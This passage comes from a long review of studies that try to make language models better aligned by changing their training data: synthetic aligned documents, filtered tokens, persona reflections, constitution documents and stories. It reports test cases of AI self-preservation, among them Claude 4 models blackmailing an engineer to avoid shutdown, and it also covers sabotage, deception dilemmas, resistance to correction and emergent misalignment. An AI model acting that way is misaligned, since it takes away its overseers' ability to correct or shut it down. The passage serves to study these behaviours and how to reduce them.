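The post-training followed the recipe for Olmo 3, a family of open models, but left out reinforcement learning and included no safety data aimed at the kinds of misbehavior in the scenarios. Tice and colleagues kept this stage simple because they wanted to use most of their compute for pretraining. They acknowledge that companies use much more extensive post-training, and leave open whether the benefits would persist after it.

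Olmo 3 7B, one of the paper's comparison models, is about the same size but was trained on far more text and went through the full post-training recipe. It chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time on the questions with documents, the same rate as the model with continued pretraining on aligned documents. An ordinary open model can apparently reach similar rates without this intervention. The comparison isn't controlled, since Olmo 3 differs in many other ways, but it suggests that the unfiltered model's 35% is a rather weak baseline. Showing that aligned documents also improve a model like Olmo 3 would be stronger evidence that companies should use them.

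Two further tests of durability had mixed results. In the final version of the harmless fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained the finished models on about 1.9 million conversations containing multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and misalignment rates stayed mostly the same. But when they fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, all four main models also became misaligned on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and aligned documents did not consistently protect against it.

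Average scores across seven benchmarks of general ability fell slightly, from 49% for the unfiltered model to 47% for each of the late versions and 45% for the model with aligned documents throughout. The researchers consider the drop minor. Their explanation is that earlier developers had carefully tuned the web data for some of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything would lower the scores. Changes in the order of the data may also have contributed.

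Some individual benchmark scores changed much more than the averages. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% when aligned documents were present throughout. It fell by about as much with misaligned documents, so the cause probably isn't aligned behavior as such. With filtered text and aligned documents throughout, PIQA didn't fall, but accuracy on grade-school math dropped from 35% to 24%. The paper reports that MMLU scores were largely unchanged, yet both late-insertion versions on unfiltered text scored 47%, compared with 53% for the unfiltered model. This pattern looks more like variation between runs than a predictable loss, and the size of any real loss is hard to estimate without more seeds.

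Lower ability can't explain the main result, though, because more guessing would move a model's misalignment rate toward 50%.

### Reception

Tice and colleagues posted a draft on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, on December 21, 2025, and asked for suggestions before submitting the paper to ICML. The draft's design was quite different from the final paper's. Synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining. The model given aligned documents had also trained on filtered text, but the model given misaligned documents had not, so the headline drop in misalignment from 41% to 4% combined the effects of filtering and adding documents.

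Several readers asked for a model trained on unfiltered text with aligned documents. The final paper made this one of its four main models and moved the combination with filtering to an appendix. One commenter suspected that the content of the documents mattered more than when they were added. The commenter suggested training an ordinary model on them at the end, and gave even odds that the benefits would last about as well. One of the researchers replied with an argument for adding documents earlier, which was that developers may want to reserve the last steps of training for capabilities. The continued-pretraining experiment is close to the commenter's proposal, and its results mostly support the commenter's guess.

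Other readers objected to the approach itself. One worried that removing discussion of AI would leave a model unable to understand why behavior such as cheating on a training task is bad, which could make it generalize worse if it later learned to cheat. The researchers replied that they didn't expect to recommend filtering, partly because a model that knew little about AI would be less useful for safety research and policy advice. Another thought the method would hide early signs of misalignment without addressing the main danger, that a capable agent with almost any goal has reasons to seek power. A two-choice test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't show whether that objection is right.

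Many comments were enthusiastic, but O'Brien recalls that when Tice and colleagues released the paper in January 2026, people on Twitter mocked it as a call for self-censorship, which it doesn't advocate. ICML 2026 later accepted the paper. The conference's policy was to publish reviews of accepted papers, but no public reviews of this one could be found in early December 2026.

Geodesic Research, the group behind the study, says it is now moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining "can do the job" and lets it work with larger, more capable open models. AI companies had also told the group that changes to midtraining would be easier for them to adopt. The paper's results support this decision if midtraining includes continued pretraining. The paper uses the term more narrowly, and midtraining in that sense was the least effective time to add aligned documents when the models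 were tested after post-training.

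## Studies that repeated the experiment at several model sizes

Most studies so far trained models of a single size, so they can't show whether an effect would be larger or smaller in a bigger model. When a forum reader asked Korbak and colleagues about this, they could only guess. OpenAI later noted that Tice and colleagues and other earlier studies hadn't tested how their interventions scale to frontier models.

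Running the same experiment at several model sizes shows how an intervention's effect changes across those sizes. If the intervention lowered the misalignment rate by 2 percentage points at 100 million parameters, 5 at 500 million and 9 at 2 billion, that would be some reason to expect a larger effect at 7 billion. If the effect shrank as models grew, the method might do nothing in the models people actually use. A single larger model would be more realistic than any of the small ones, but it wouldn't show whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

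The smaller models in a series add relatively little compute, because the compute needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square of model size. In a series of six models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the five smaller models together need about 42% as much compute as the largest.

Finding a test that works at every model size is hard. An effect may seem to appear suddenly at a certain size only because models that large can follow the questions. Prediction error on a chosen kind of text avoids this problem because researchers can compute it even for tiny models, but it is a less direct measure of behavior.

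### Filtering individual tokens at six sizes

Rathi and Radford trained compute-optimal models at six sizes and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared this with removing individual tokens, since an article about growing vegetables may contain a single clause about salmonella. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. One version of the method kept these tokens in the input but didn't train the models to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

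The smaller models were too weak for medical exams, so the study measured prediction error on medical papers. The researchers first trained unfiltered models and plotted their error against training compute. For each filtered model, they then found the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would have had the same error. If the filtered model used compute C_f, the slowdown is

C_f / C_b

The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token replacement. According to the formula for compute-optimal training, the model trained on filtered documents predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with replaced tokens about as well as one with 22 million.

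The 7,000 is a rough figure because it seems to depend on extending the trend line down to a model with 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any in the main series. The measure also favors token filtering somewhat, because that method directly stops a model from learning to predict medical words. But the largest models could take multiple-choice exams, and the filtered ones scored near chance on two medical tests with little or no loss in other subjects.

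Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical text to test how hard it is to put the knowledge back, which the slowdown doesn't measure. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to pretraining compute, to catch up with the unfiltered model, so in this respect filtering got weaker with size. But it weakened more slowly than a leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to recover as a model treated with that method.

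In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering that began 40% of the way through training was roughly ten times less effective than filtering from the start. The researchers suspect that their results extend to filtering for misalignment, but didn't test this. They also warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a search tool.

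### Writing a persona into the pretraining text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added text instead of removing it, and ran their main comparison at two model sizes.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them as the assistant. If that's right, the assistant's values depend on which characters were in the web data. Minder and colleagues started from this theory and wanted to supply the character themselves, beginning with the first training token.

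The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 short articles on dignity, safety, honesty, relationships, wellbeing and the use of power, modeled closely on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They then used the SafeLM classifier to find harmful documents in their training text and annotated all of them, along with an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text, for a total of about 10% of all documents. They included the harmless text so that the new character wouldn't speak only in response to harmful material.

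To annotate a document, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B read it up to a random point and wrote a short first-person reflection on the text so far. The researchers inserted the reflection at that point, after a special token that marks the assistant's voice. Reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

The instructions for the model that graded sample reflections include the opening of a good reflection, in which the speaker has just come across a statement that autism is a capital crime. The complete reflection might say that the statement threatens people for being disabled and cite articles 2.3 (hate speech) and 1.3 (equal treatment). A reflection on a recipe should be one short sentence saying that nothing is at stake.

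The models learned to predict the document and the reflection, but not the special token. The researchers also kept the models from using the reflection when processing the rest of the document, so they processed the original text as if nothing had interrupted it.

The researchers then used post-training to connect this voice to the assistant, a step they call persona binding. They had Qwen answer 300,000 user requests, about 10% of them related to safety, in the same reflective style and with citations to the constitution. The special token also came before each answer. Every model in the main comparison received this post-training, including those that had never seen a reflection before, so any difference between them should come from pretraining.

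### Matching the early and late versions

The study trained five versions at each scale. The names in this table are simpler than those in the paper.

| Version | Documents flagged as harmful | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Kept | None |
| Filtered | Excluded from learning | None |
| Early | Kept | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Kept | In midtraining only |
| Early and late | Kept | Throughout pretraining, then again in midtraining |

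The comparison between the early and late versions fixes a weakness in the work of Tice and colleagues, where the amount of synthetic text changed along with its timing. Here both versions learned from the same reflections the same number of times.

They did this by controlling which tokens counted toward the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. A model can read a token as context without being trained to predict it. For an annotated document d with a reflection r, both versions were trained to raise

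log p(d) + log p(r | the part of d before r)

The early version learned both terms together. The late version learned the first term during ordinary pretraining, when the document appeared without its reflection. In midtraining the document returned with the reflection added, and only the reflection counted. (One appendix says that only harmful documents returned at this stage, but the number of training steps fits the main text's account, in which all the annotated documents did.)

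The early and late versions differ in more than timing. The late models processed the annotated documents twice, although the second time the documents served only as context. Each repeated document also took up a whole training sequence, mostly padding, so the late stage at the larger scale lasted about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000. The late version learned all its reflections while the learning rate was falling to zero, whereas the early version learned most of them at the full rate. These differences could favor either version, so the experiment compares two realistic ways of using the same reflections but doesn't completely isolate the effect of timing.

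The smaller models have 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The larger ones have 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Each smaller run took about 10 hours on 80 GH200 chips, or 790 chip-hours, and each larger run took 40 hours on 160 chips, or 6,300 chip-hours. The late stage added 220 chip-hours to each smaller run and 1,900 to each larger one, mostly because of the padding.

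The late version starts from a checkpoint of the standard version, and the combined version starts from a checkpoint of the early version, so the five versions required only three full pretraining runs. By this count, pretraining took about 2,800 chip-hours at the smaller scale and 22,700 at the larger. Writing the 51.4 million reflections for the larger models took another 13,000 chip-hours, about twice as many as training one of those models.

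Minder and colleagues don't say why they chose these two sizes. The smaller model may have 1.7 billion parameters because it has the same architecture as SafeLM, which they use for comparison.

### Results at 3 billion parameters

The first test has 678 questions, each describing a situation and four possible actions, only one of which fits the constitution. The models don't see the constitution during the test. The early version chose correctly 66.7% of the time and the standard version 55.2%. The late version did only slightly better than the standard one.

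The second test uses two-choice dilemmas that the training data didn't target. In one, an AI discovers that researchers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report the fabrication or hide it so that patients keep access to the drug. Hiding it counts as deception, one of several kinds of risky behavior in the test. The early version chose risky actions about 18 percentage points less often than the standard version and 19 points less often than the late one, so late reflections had no benefit on this test.

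The labels in this set of dilemmas were unreliable. When the researchers checked them with another model, it rated only 43% of the risk labels clearly correct. The researchers kept only the dilemmas with correct labels, and they report that the versions ranked in the same order whichever dilemmas they included, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the result.

The early version's choices also put truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the standard, filtered and late versions put learning and creativity first. The researchers hoped for this result, because the constitution covers truthfulness and justice at length and doesn't mention learning or creativity.

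The important exception was dilemmas about whether an AI should resist attempts to correct or modify it, where the standard version made the fewest risky choices. Willingness to accept correction is one of the main things alignment researchers want from an AI, but none of the 35 articles addresses it. The constitution is mostly about how people should treat one another. A different constitution might change this result, but the study doesn't test one.

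Across eight sets of attacks, all three versions with reflections complied with harmful requests less often than the standard and filtered versions, and the late version did at least as well as the early one. The combined version complied with 12% of harmful requests on average. None of the three refused many more harmless requests. The researchers suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals learned in post-training. The post-training examples also included refusals, but not the choices in the dilemmas, so early training may have had less to add to refusal.

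Tice and colleagues found that documents added at the very end worked about as well after post-training as documents added throughout, which seems to conflict with the advantage of early reflections here. But many of their test questions had matching documents, while the dilemmas here were new. Perhaps late training is enough to teach behavior that closely resembles the added text, and early training helps that behavior carry over to new situations. This can't fully explain the conflict, because the early version also did better on questions about the constitution, which the reflections covered directly.

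Removing documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful did little to improve the filtered version, but this was a poor test of filtering because much of the removed text was ordinary. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents with the classifier's highest harm score, it agreed with the score for only 2.7% of them and rated 61% as harmless or nearly so.

### Does the advantage of starting early grow with scale?

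Minder and colleagues say that the benefits of early reflections grow with the pretraining budget. This table gives the early version's lead in percentage points, where a positive number means it was better aligned.

| Test | Lead over late, smaller scale | Lead over late, larger scale | Lead over standard, smaller scale | Lead over standard, larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in dilemmas | about 4 | 19 | 2 | 18 |
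| Hard constitution questions | about 7 | 14 | about 6 | 18 |
| All constitution questions | 9 | about the same | 11 | 11 to 12 |

The increase on the dilemmas is large, but two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend. These results are consistent with the lead continuing to grow, leveling off or shrinking at the next size.

Other things also changed along with model size. The larger models had about 1.8 times as many parameters and trained on 5 times as many tokens, so training compute rose almost ninefold. They trained on about 167 tokens per parameter, compared with 59 for the smaller models. They also had about five times as many annotated documents and a somewhat different architecture. "Pretraining budget" is a fair name for this combination, but the results don't show that larger models benefit more from early reflections. A 1.7-billion-parameter model might show the same advantage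 if it trained on 500 billion tokens.

Training the smaller model on 500 billion tokens and the larger one on 100 billion would help to separate these causes. At the reported speeds, the early and standard versions of both would take about 10,400 chip-hours in total, less than half the chip-hours used at the larger scale. Using the checkpoints saved during pretraining might take even less compute. The team could take the 3-billion-parameter models at 100 billion tokens, lower the learning rate over a short final stage and apply the usual post-training. If the early version already had a large lead over the standard one, model size would be the more likely explanation. Otherwise, the extra text probably mattered more.

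The smaller models may also have been too weak for the tests. The standard version scored 26% on the full set of constitution questions, where guessing would score 25%. All five versions chose the risky action between 63% and 67% of the time on the dilemmas. Random choices would give at least 50%, and more if both options are risky in some dilemmas, which the scoring rules allow. The smaller models might have absorbed the same values but been unable to apply them to a complicated dilemma.

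In that case, the lead grew because the larger models understood the questions, and there would be no reason to expect it to keep growing once they understood nearly all of them. This can't be the full explanation, because the early version already had an 11-point lead on the full set of constitution questions at the smaller scale. But it's plausible for the dilemmas, where the change was largest.

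The constitution questions will be little use for testing much larger models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that was neither trained on this constitution nor shown it, answered 94% of a sample correctly. A standard version that large would get few questions wrong, so the early version's lead can't keep growing. Models of that size would need harder tests, preferably of what they do over a long task.

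Variation between seeds is another problem. The study ran each version once at each scale, and its confidence intervals reflect differences between test questions, not between training runs. Suppose again that results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The change in lead between the two scales depends on four models, so its standard error would be

3 × √4 = 6 points

The lead over the late version grew by about 15 points on dilemmas and 7 points on hard constitution questions. Assuming a variation of 3 points, the first increase would be 2.5 standard errors, which would be hard to dismiss as chance, but the second would be only a little over one. The true variation could be larger or smaller, and the combined version isn't an independent repeat because it shares most of its training with the early one.

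The 19-point lead at the larger scale is better supported than the claim that the lead grows with model size. It shows that early reflections can have a large effect that late ones don't, at least with this recipe.

### Experiments run only at the smaller scale

Minder and colleagues tried seven changes to the early version, each on a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Seven runs at that scale take about 5,500 chip-hours. At the larger scale, they would have taken around 44,000, almost twice as many as the main comparison.

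In two of the seven models, third-person reflections or plain summaries replaced the first-person reflections. Both scored close to the standard version on the constitution questions, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from adding clean, well-written text. Annotating only harmful or only harmless documents also worked less well, as did training on the reflections while excluding the harmful documents from the loss. Placing reflections at the end of each document lowered the constitution score, and replacing them with reasons for refusing made the models easier to attack. The original design had the best overall results.

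These comparisons are useful for the constitution questions and harmful requests, where reflections already had an effect at this scale. They can't show which parts of the design matter for the dilemmas, because the main benefit there appeared only at the larger scale. The version with reasons for refusing did better on the dilemmas than the original design, but the differences between models were so small that this result is hard to interpret. Researchers who choose a method on small models and then scale it up risk settling on a design before the effect they care about is visible.

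### Dependence on post-training

At the larger scale, the early version's advantage on dilemmas also depended on the special post-training. It chose risky actions 2.8 points less often than the standard version before post-training and 18.2 points less often afterward. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same requests with their original answers.

The reflections did have an effect that post-training alone couldn't produce. In another experiment, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early version still cited those articles about a fifth as often as usual, on average, while the standard version never did. Citing an article is very different from acting on it, but the result shows that the assistant can draw on text it saw only in pretraining.

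A company using this method would need to change its post-training as well as its pretraining data. It would also want to know whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, which this study didn't use. The researchers list that question among their main open ones.

Further training on chemistry text made all versions less aligned on the constitution questions and dilemmas, though the versions with early reflections remained more aligned than the others. Resistance to harmful requests declined much more. On one set of direct requests, compliance rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the new data restored most of what the models had lost.

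Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small compared with commercial ones and call tests at larger scale the most important next step. They measured the probabilities the models assigned to each answer because models of this size often hedged or refused when asked to write one. More capable models could be tested for deception and other misbehavior over longer tasks. The late versions lost a little general ability at the larger scale but not at the smaller one, which could be random variation or a real effect.

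### Reception

The team had already posted its results for the smaller models on the forum LessWrong in a preliminary report, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, reflections worked better against harmful requests when they were present from the start than when they came only in midtraining.

One reader asked for error bars and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. The researchers added error bars, and some of them overlapped. The reader then pointed out that most of the difference came from one set of attacks, on which the early model complied with none of the requests and the late model complied with about 6%. The researchers agreed that their tests were too easy to separate the models well and said they were looking for better ones.

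The full paper used eight sets of attacks instead of five, including some much stronger ones, and found that late reflections worked at least as well as early ones at both scales. The better tests reversed the earlier conclusion, even though the model sizes stayed the same. Better tests could also reverse the newer result on dilemmas, although the difference there is much larger.

The two reports also have different results for the special token. In the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* forum report, reflections stopped helping against attacks when post-training used a different token from pretraining. In the paper, matching the token made little difference, and the style of the answers mattered more.

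Another reader worried that reflections written by a weaker model would hold back a stronger one, which might learn to imitate the writer's abilities along with its values. The authors replied that they hadn't seen a significant loss of general ability and that reflections were a small part of the training text. That is reassuring for models of this size, but Qwen, which wrote the reflections, was far more capable than any model they trained. A company training a frontier model may not have a more capable model to write them.

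The researchers said they planned to use the method at production scale in future versions of Apertus, an open Swiss language model. That would add a third model size to the trend, but it would test the advantage of starting early only if the developers also trained a matching version that started the method late.

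## Continued training of released models and of companies' own models

Minder and colleagues used almost 23,000 chip-hours to pretrain models at the larger of their two scales, 3 billion parameters. Researchers who continue training a finished model can work with a much more capable one using a tiny fraction of that compute, but they don't control its earlier training data. Companies have an advantage when they do this with their own models, because they know what was in the earlier data and can change their regular training if an experiment works.

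### How the procedure works

A base model is the natural starting point because the new documents resemble the text it was trained on, and post-training can follow in the usual order. Some researchers start from a finished assistant instead because it can already answer questions, but training an assistant on plain documents can damage it. One team did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with no public base version, and found that up to 10% of its answers turned into gibberish, apparently because the model had lost the ability to end a reply.

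Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, used a workaround called grafting for one of their models. They trained the base version on their documents, measured how much each weight had changed, and added the same changes to the public assistant version:

W_new = W_assistant + (W_base after training − W_base before training)

This avoids repeating the developer's post-training, which outsiders usually can't do. It relies on the two versions being similar enough that the same change has roughly the same effect in both.

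To produce the documents, researchers usually write a short description of the fact, rule or character they want to teach. A language model then proposes document types, settings and audiences, and writes texts for each combination. Without this structure, the texts quickly become repetitive. One team found that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in its synthetic data, and changed its prompts to include random names and a list of things to avoid.

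Next, researchers decide how much replay data to mix in. Baines and colleagues used equal amounts of replay and synthetic data, so a run with 100 million synthetic tokens processed 200 million in total. Replay helps preserve the model's earlier abilities and makes it less likely to mention the new material in unrelated conversations. Some researchers leave replay out so that the model mentions the material more often. This makes an effect easier to detect but the experiment less like ordinary training.

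The last choice before training is how much of the model to change. Full training updates every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds a matrix B with d rows and r columns, and a matrix A with r rows and k columns. The model then uses

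W + (α/r) × BA

in place of W. The rank r determines how many parameters LoRA adds, and α how strongly they count. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 32 adjusts 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

LoRA mainly saves memory, because the training program stores several extra numbers for every parameter it updates. It saves less arithmetic, because the program still runs the whole model and traces errors back through it, skipping only the calculation of updates for the frozen parameters. This reduces the arithmetic from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4.

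However, BA can change W in only r independent directions, which may be enough to teach a preference but not a large body of knowledge. Baines and colleagues updated all the weights when training on documents, and used LoRA only in a later stage that taught the models a specific task.

After the documents comes the usual post-training.

### Compassion for animals in an 8-billion-parameter model

Experiments of this kind can be small. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a few thousand documents meant to make it more compassionate toward animals. They chose this value partly because they expect AI to greatly affect animals' lives. Developers also pay it little attention in post-training, so the effect of new documents is easier to isolate than for a value such as honesty.

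Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, wrote the documents from a template that combined a randomly chosen institution, subject, document type and style of argument. The documents describe animal welfare as something competent organizations consider because it leads to better results, and they never tell the reader to care about animals. Many also credit Berkeley researchers with finding that well-trained AI assistants develop empathy for other species without anyone teaching them to.

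The prompt specified authoritative writing with "realistic statistics," and the model made them up. In one sample, an ecologist tells a planning commission that Gardens by the Bay reduced the displacement of urban foxes by 65%, though Singapore has no wild foxes.

For comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained another copy on about the same number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies started from the Instruct version of Llama, which Meta had already post-trained, so that both would be good at answering questions. The amounts of text were very different. The copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens and the other from 0.19 million, because only the answers counted in training and they averaged 74 tokens. (The 5.12 million may be an upper limit, since it equals 2,500 documents of 2,048 tokens each and the paper elsewhere puts the document collection at 3 million.)

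Training on 5.12 million tokens would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND. That is around 13 minutes on one H100 at the rate Tice and colleagues achieved, though the actual runs were probably slower because they used 32-bit numbers.

The main test, ANIMA, has 26 questions. One asks how to relocate a colony of foxes from a city park. In another, a farmer asks about spraying 1,200 acres of corn for aphids and doesn't mention animal welfare. A language model grades each answer as pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the answer offers less harmful alternatives or admits uncertainty. The researchers asked every question 30 times and tested the models again after ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals.

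| Ordinary instruction tuning afterward | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents had a large advantage at first, but it was gone after 5,000 examples. That model lost about 25 points, while the other gained 11. The paper concludes that training on documents was more robust to later tuning, which is a generous reading of these numbers.

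That gain is strange because the extra examples weren't about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that differences in format between their own questions and the ordinary ones contributed to it. If so, ANIMA measures both how fully a model answers questions and how much concern for animals its answers show. The base version of Llama scored about 10%, and ordinary instruction tuning alone raised this to 17–20%.

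A different control gives a more favorable result. The researchers trained another copy of the model on documents about urban density, produced in the same way, and then trained both copies on 5,000 ordinary examples. The copy trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%, so the documents still seemed to have an effect after tuning, even though they no longer had an advantage over questions and answers. This control is a better test of whether documents work because both copies trained on the same kind of text for about as long.

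The model trained on animal documents also gave more compassionate answers about people, although Brazilek and Tidmarsh say people never appeared in the training data. But it deferred less to its users, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the documents may have made it harder to correct. A standard test of willingness to accept correction showed no change. This suggests that training aimed at one value can affect others, and that a standard test may miss the effect.

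The grading is a weakness because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the documents, and the researchers hadn't yet compared its grades with those of human experts. It may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own writing. Such a bias could also explain their finding that Gemini's documents worked better than those by two rival models (46.7%, compared with 37.3% and 38.4%). They attribute the difference to how companies train their models, but they trained only one model on each set of documents.

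### Why the animal study may overstate or understate the effect

Brazilek and Tidmarsh say that continued pretraining may have given their documents more influence than they would have had earlier, because the model was trained on them last before tuning. But they also say the results may be a lower bound on what the documents would achieve if mixed in throughout pretraining, because Tice and colleagues found late insertion somewhat less effective.

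Both could be true, the first right after training and the second once post-training begins. But the evidence for a lower bound is mixed. Continued pretraining did about as well as full runs in Tice and colleagues' final results, while late reflections had little effect on the values of the models Minder and colleagues trained.

The two researchers also tried to explain why tuning weakened their effect so much when Tice and colleagues had found a more lasting one. They suggest that the order of training matters, because they trained an already tuned assistant and Tice and colleagues trained base models. However, they had already run an experiment that they describe as starting from the base version of Llama, and tuning greatly reduced the effect there too. The amount of text could also explain the difference. Even in their short late runs, Tice and colleagues used about 500 million synthetic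 tokens, roughly 100 times as many as the two researchers used.

The researchers used LoRA because full training would have needed more compute than they had. They chose continued pretraining because it is far easier to test than pretraining and might give similar results. They also hoped that a low LoRA rank would push the model to learn general features of the documents instead of memorizing them. That idea is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it by comparing ranks or including a fully trained model.

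On whether so few documents could influence a frontier model, they cite research in which a few hundred samples were enough to teach models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to respond to a trigger phrase with gibberish. This is encouraging but not very close to the case at hand, because a model can learn a trigger phrase as an isolated habit, while compassion has to influence answers to questions the documents never mention.

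### Documents about a model specification

Some developers write a specification of how their model should behave and why. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026, Anthropic's alignment research blog) proposes teaching a model the content of its specification before training it on examples of good behavior.

The reasoning is that training examples can be ambiguous. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to refuse when users ask for help reading a partner's private messages. The assistant might learn to protect people's privacy, or it might learn to avoid questions about relationships. Both lessons fit the examples equally well, but they lead to different answers when an employer asks for help reading its staff's messages. If the model has first been trained on many documents explaining that its developer values privacy, it should be more likely to learn the intended lesson.

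According to Anthropic's summary, the method shapes and improves how models generalize from the later alignment training. Baines and colleagues credit the study as the first to show that documents can improve behavior that the later examples don't demonstrate. They saw the same effect in their own models but found it easy to disrupt.

The method suits continued pretraining well because a specification is a new document that the developer can revise, and repeating a short training stage after each revision takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. The result also depends heavily on later training, since the documents are supposed to influence how a model interprets it.

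### Anthropic's constitution and stories

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this kind of training on its own models. In a fictional test scenario, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI character in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

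If the model was falling back on stories, training it on better ones might help. The researchers had a base model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Training on 14 million tokens of this fiction significantly reduced misalignment, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

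They then scaled up with documents about the constitution itself. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and drafted texts for each. Another copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote every draft, and a final step scored the documents and removed the weak ones. The instructions called for varied tones, including criticism of the constitution, and banned invented facts about the outside world.

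The blackmail rate kept falling as the collection grew, up to the largest size tested, 350 million tokens. In the best reported case, a large collection that emphasized positive stories lowered the rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) that showed AIs setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm. This reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. The researchers don't know whether this psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would have the same effect.

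The models also learned the constitution better from documents than from the same information rewritten as chats. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents. But the models had not fully adopted the character, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Its average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. The starting points and tests differed from those used with documents, so this doesn't prove that conversations work better. Still, the conversations had a large effect with a hundredth as much text, so a team with a small budget should probably try conversations like these before writing hundreds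 of millions of tokens of documents. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of the various methods add up.

They also tested whether the effect of the documents survives reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents were better aligned than the fourth at the start and remained so.

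A reader on LessWrong found this test suspiciously easy because it left out reinforcement learning for helpfulness or capabilities. The reader thought the models had blackmailed people to be helpful, so training that rewards getting things done might bring the blackmail back. Kutasov and colleagues say they chose harmlessness training because it was the most likely to reduce misalignment. This gave the version without documents a good chance to catch up, but it didn't. Nothing in the test pushed the models toward misalignment, however, so the reader's question remains open.

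Other readers objected to a forum headline that called Claude "alignment-pretrained," because Claude was trained on the documents after pretraining. Another commenter accepted the results but doubted that they would carry over to far more powerful models with more ways to act.

### What Anthropic doesn't disclose

*Teaching Claude Why* gives dataset sizes but not parameter counts or compute. It identifies the models only by product name or as "Sonnet-class" and "Haiku-class." Readers therefore can't compare the results with those of other studies by model size, or tell how the effect changes with size. Kutasov and colleagues say they have applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but that they have no systematic evidence about scaling.

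Training a hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model on 350 million tokens would take about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for one of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs by Tice and colleagues. Even if the real model were ten times larger, the training would be cheap for a company. Writing and revising the documents may well have cost more than the training.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models, which were chosen for a reason unrelated to size. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail test, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it. Researchers who continue training someone else's model can rarely rule out such exposure, and doing so gets harder as more tests and papers about them appear on the web.

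Baines and colleagues complain that researchers in this area write, mix and train on documents in different ways, and that these details aren't always public. They concede that their own methods may not match those companies use.

### OpenAI's test of existing documents

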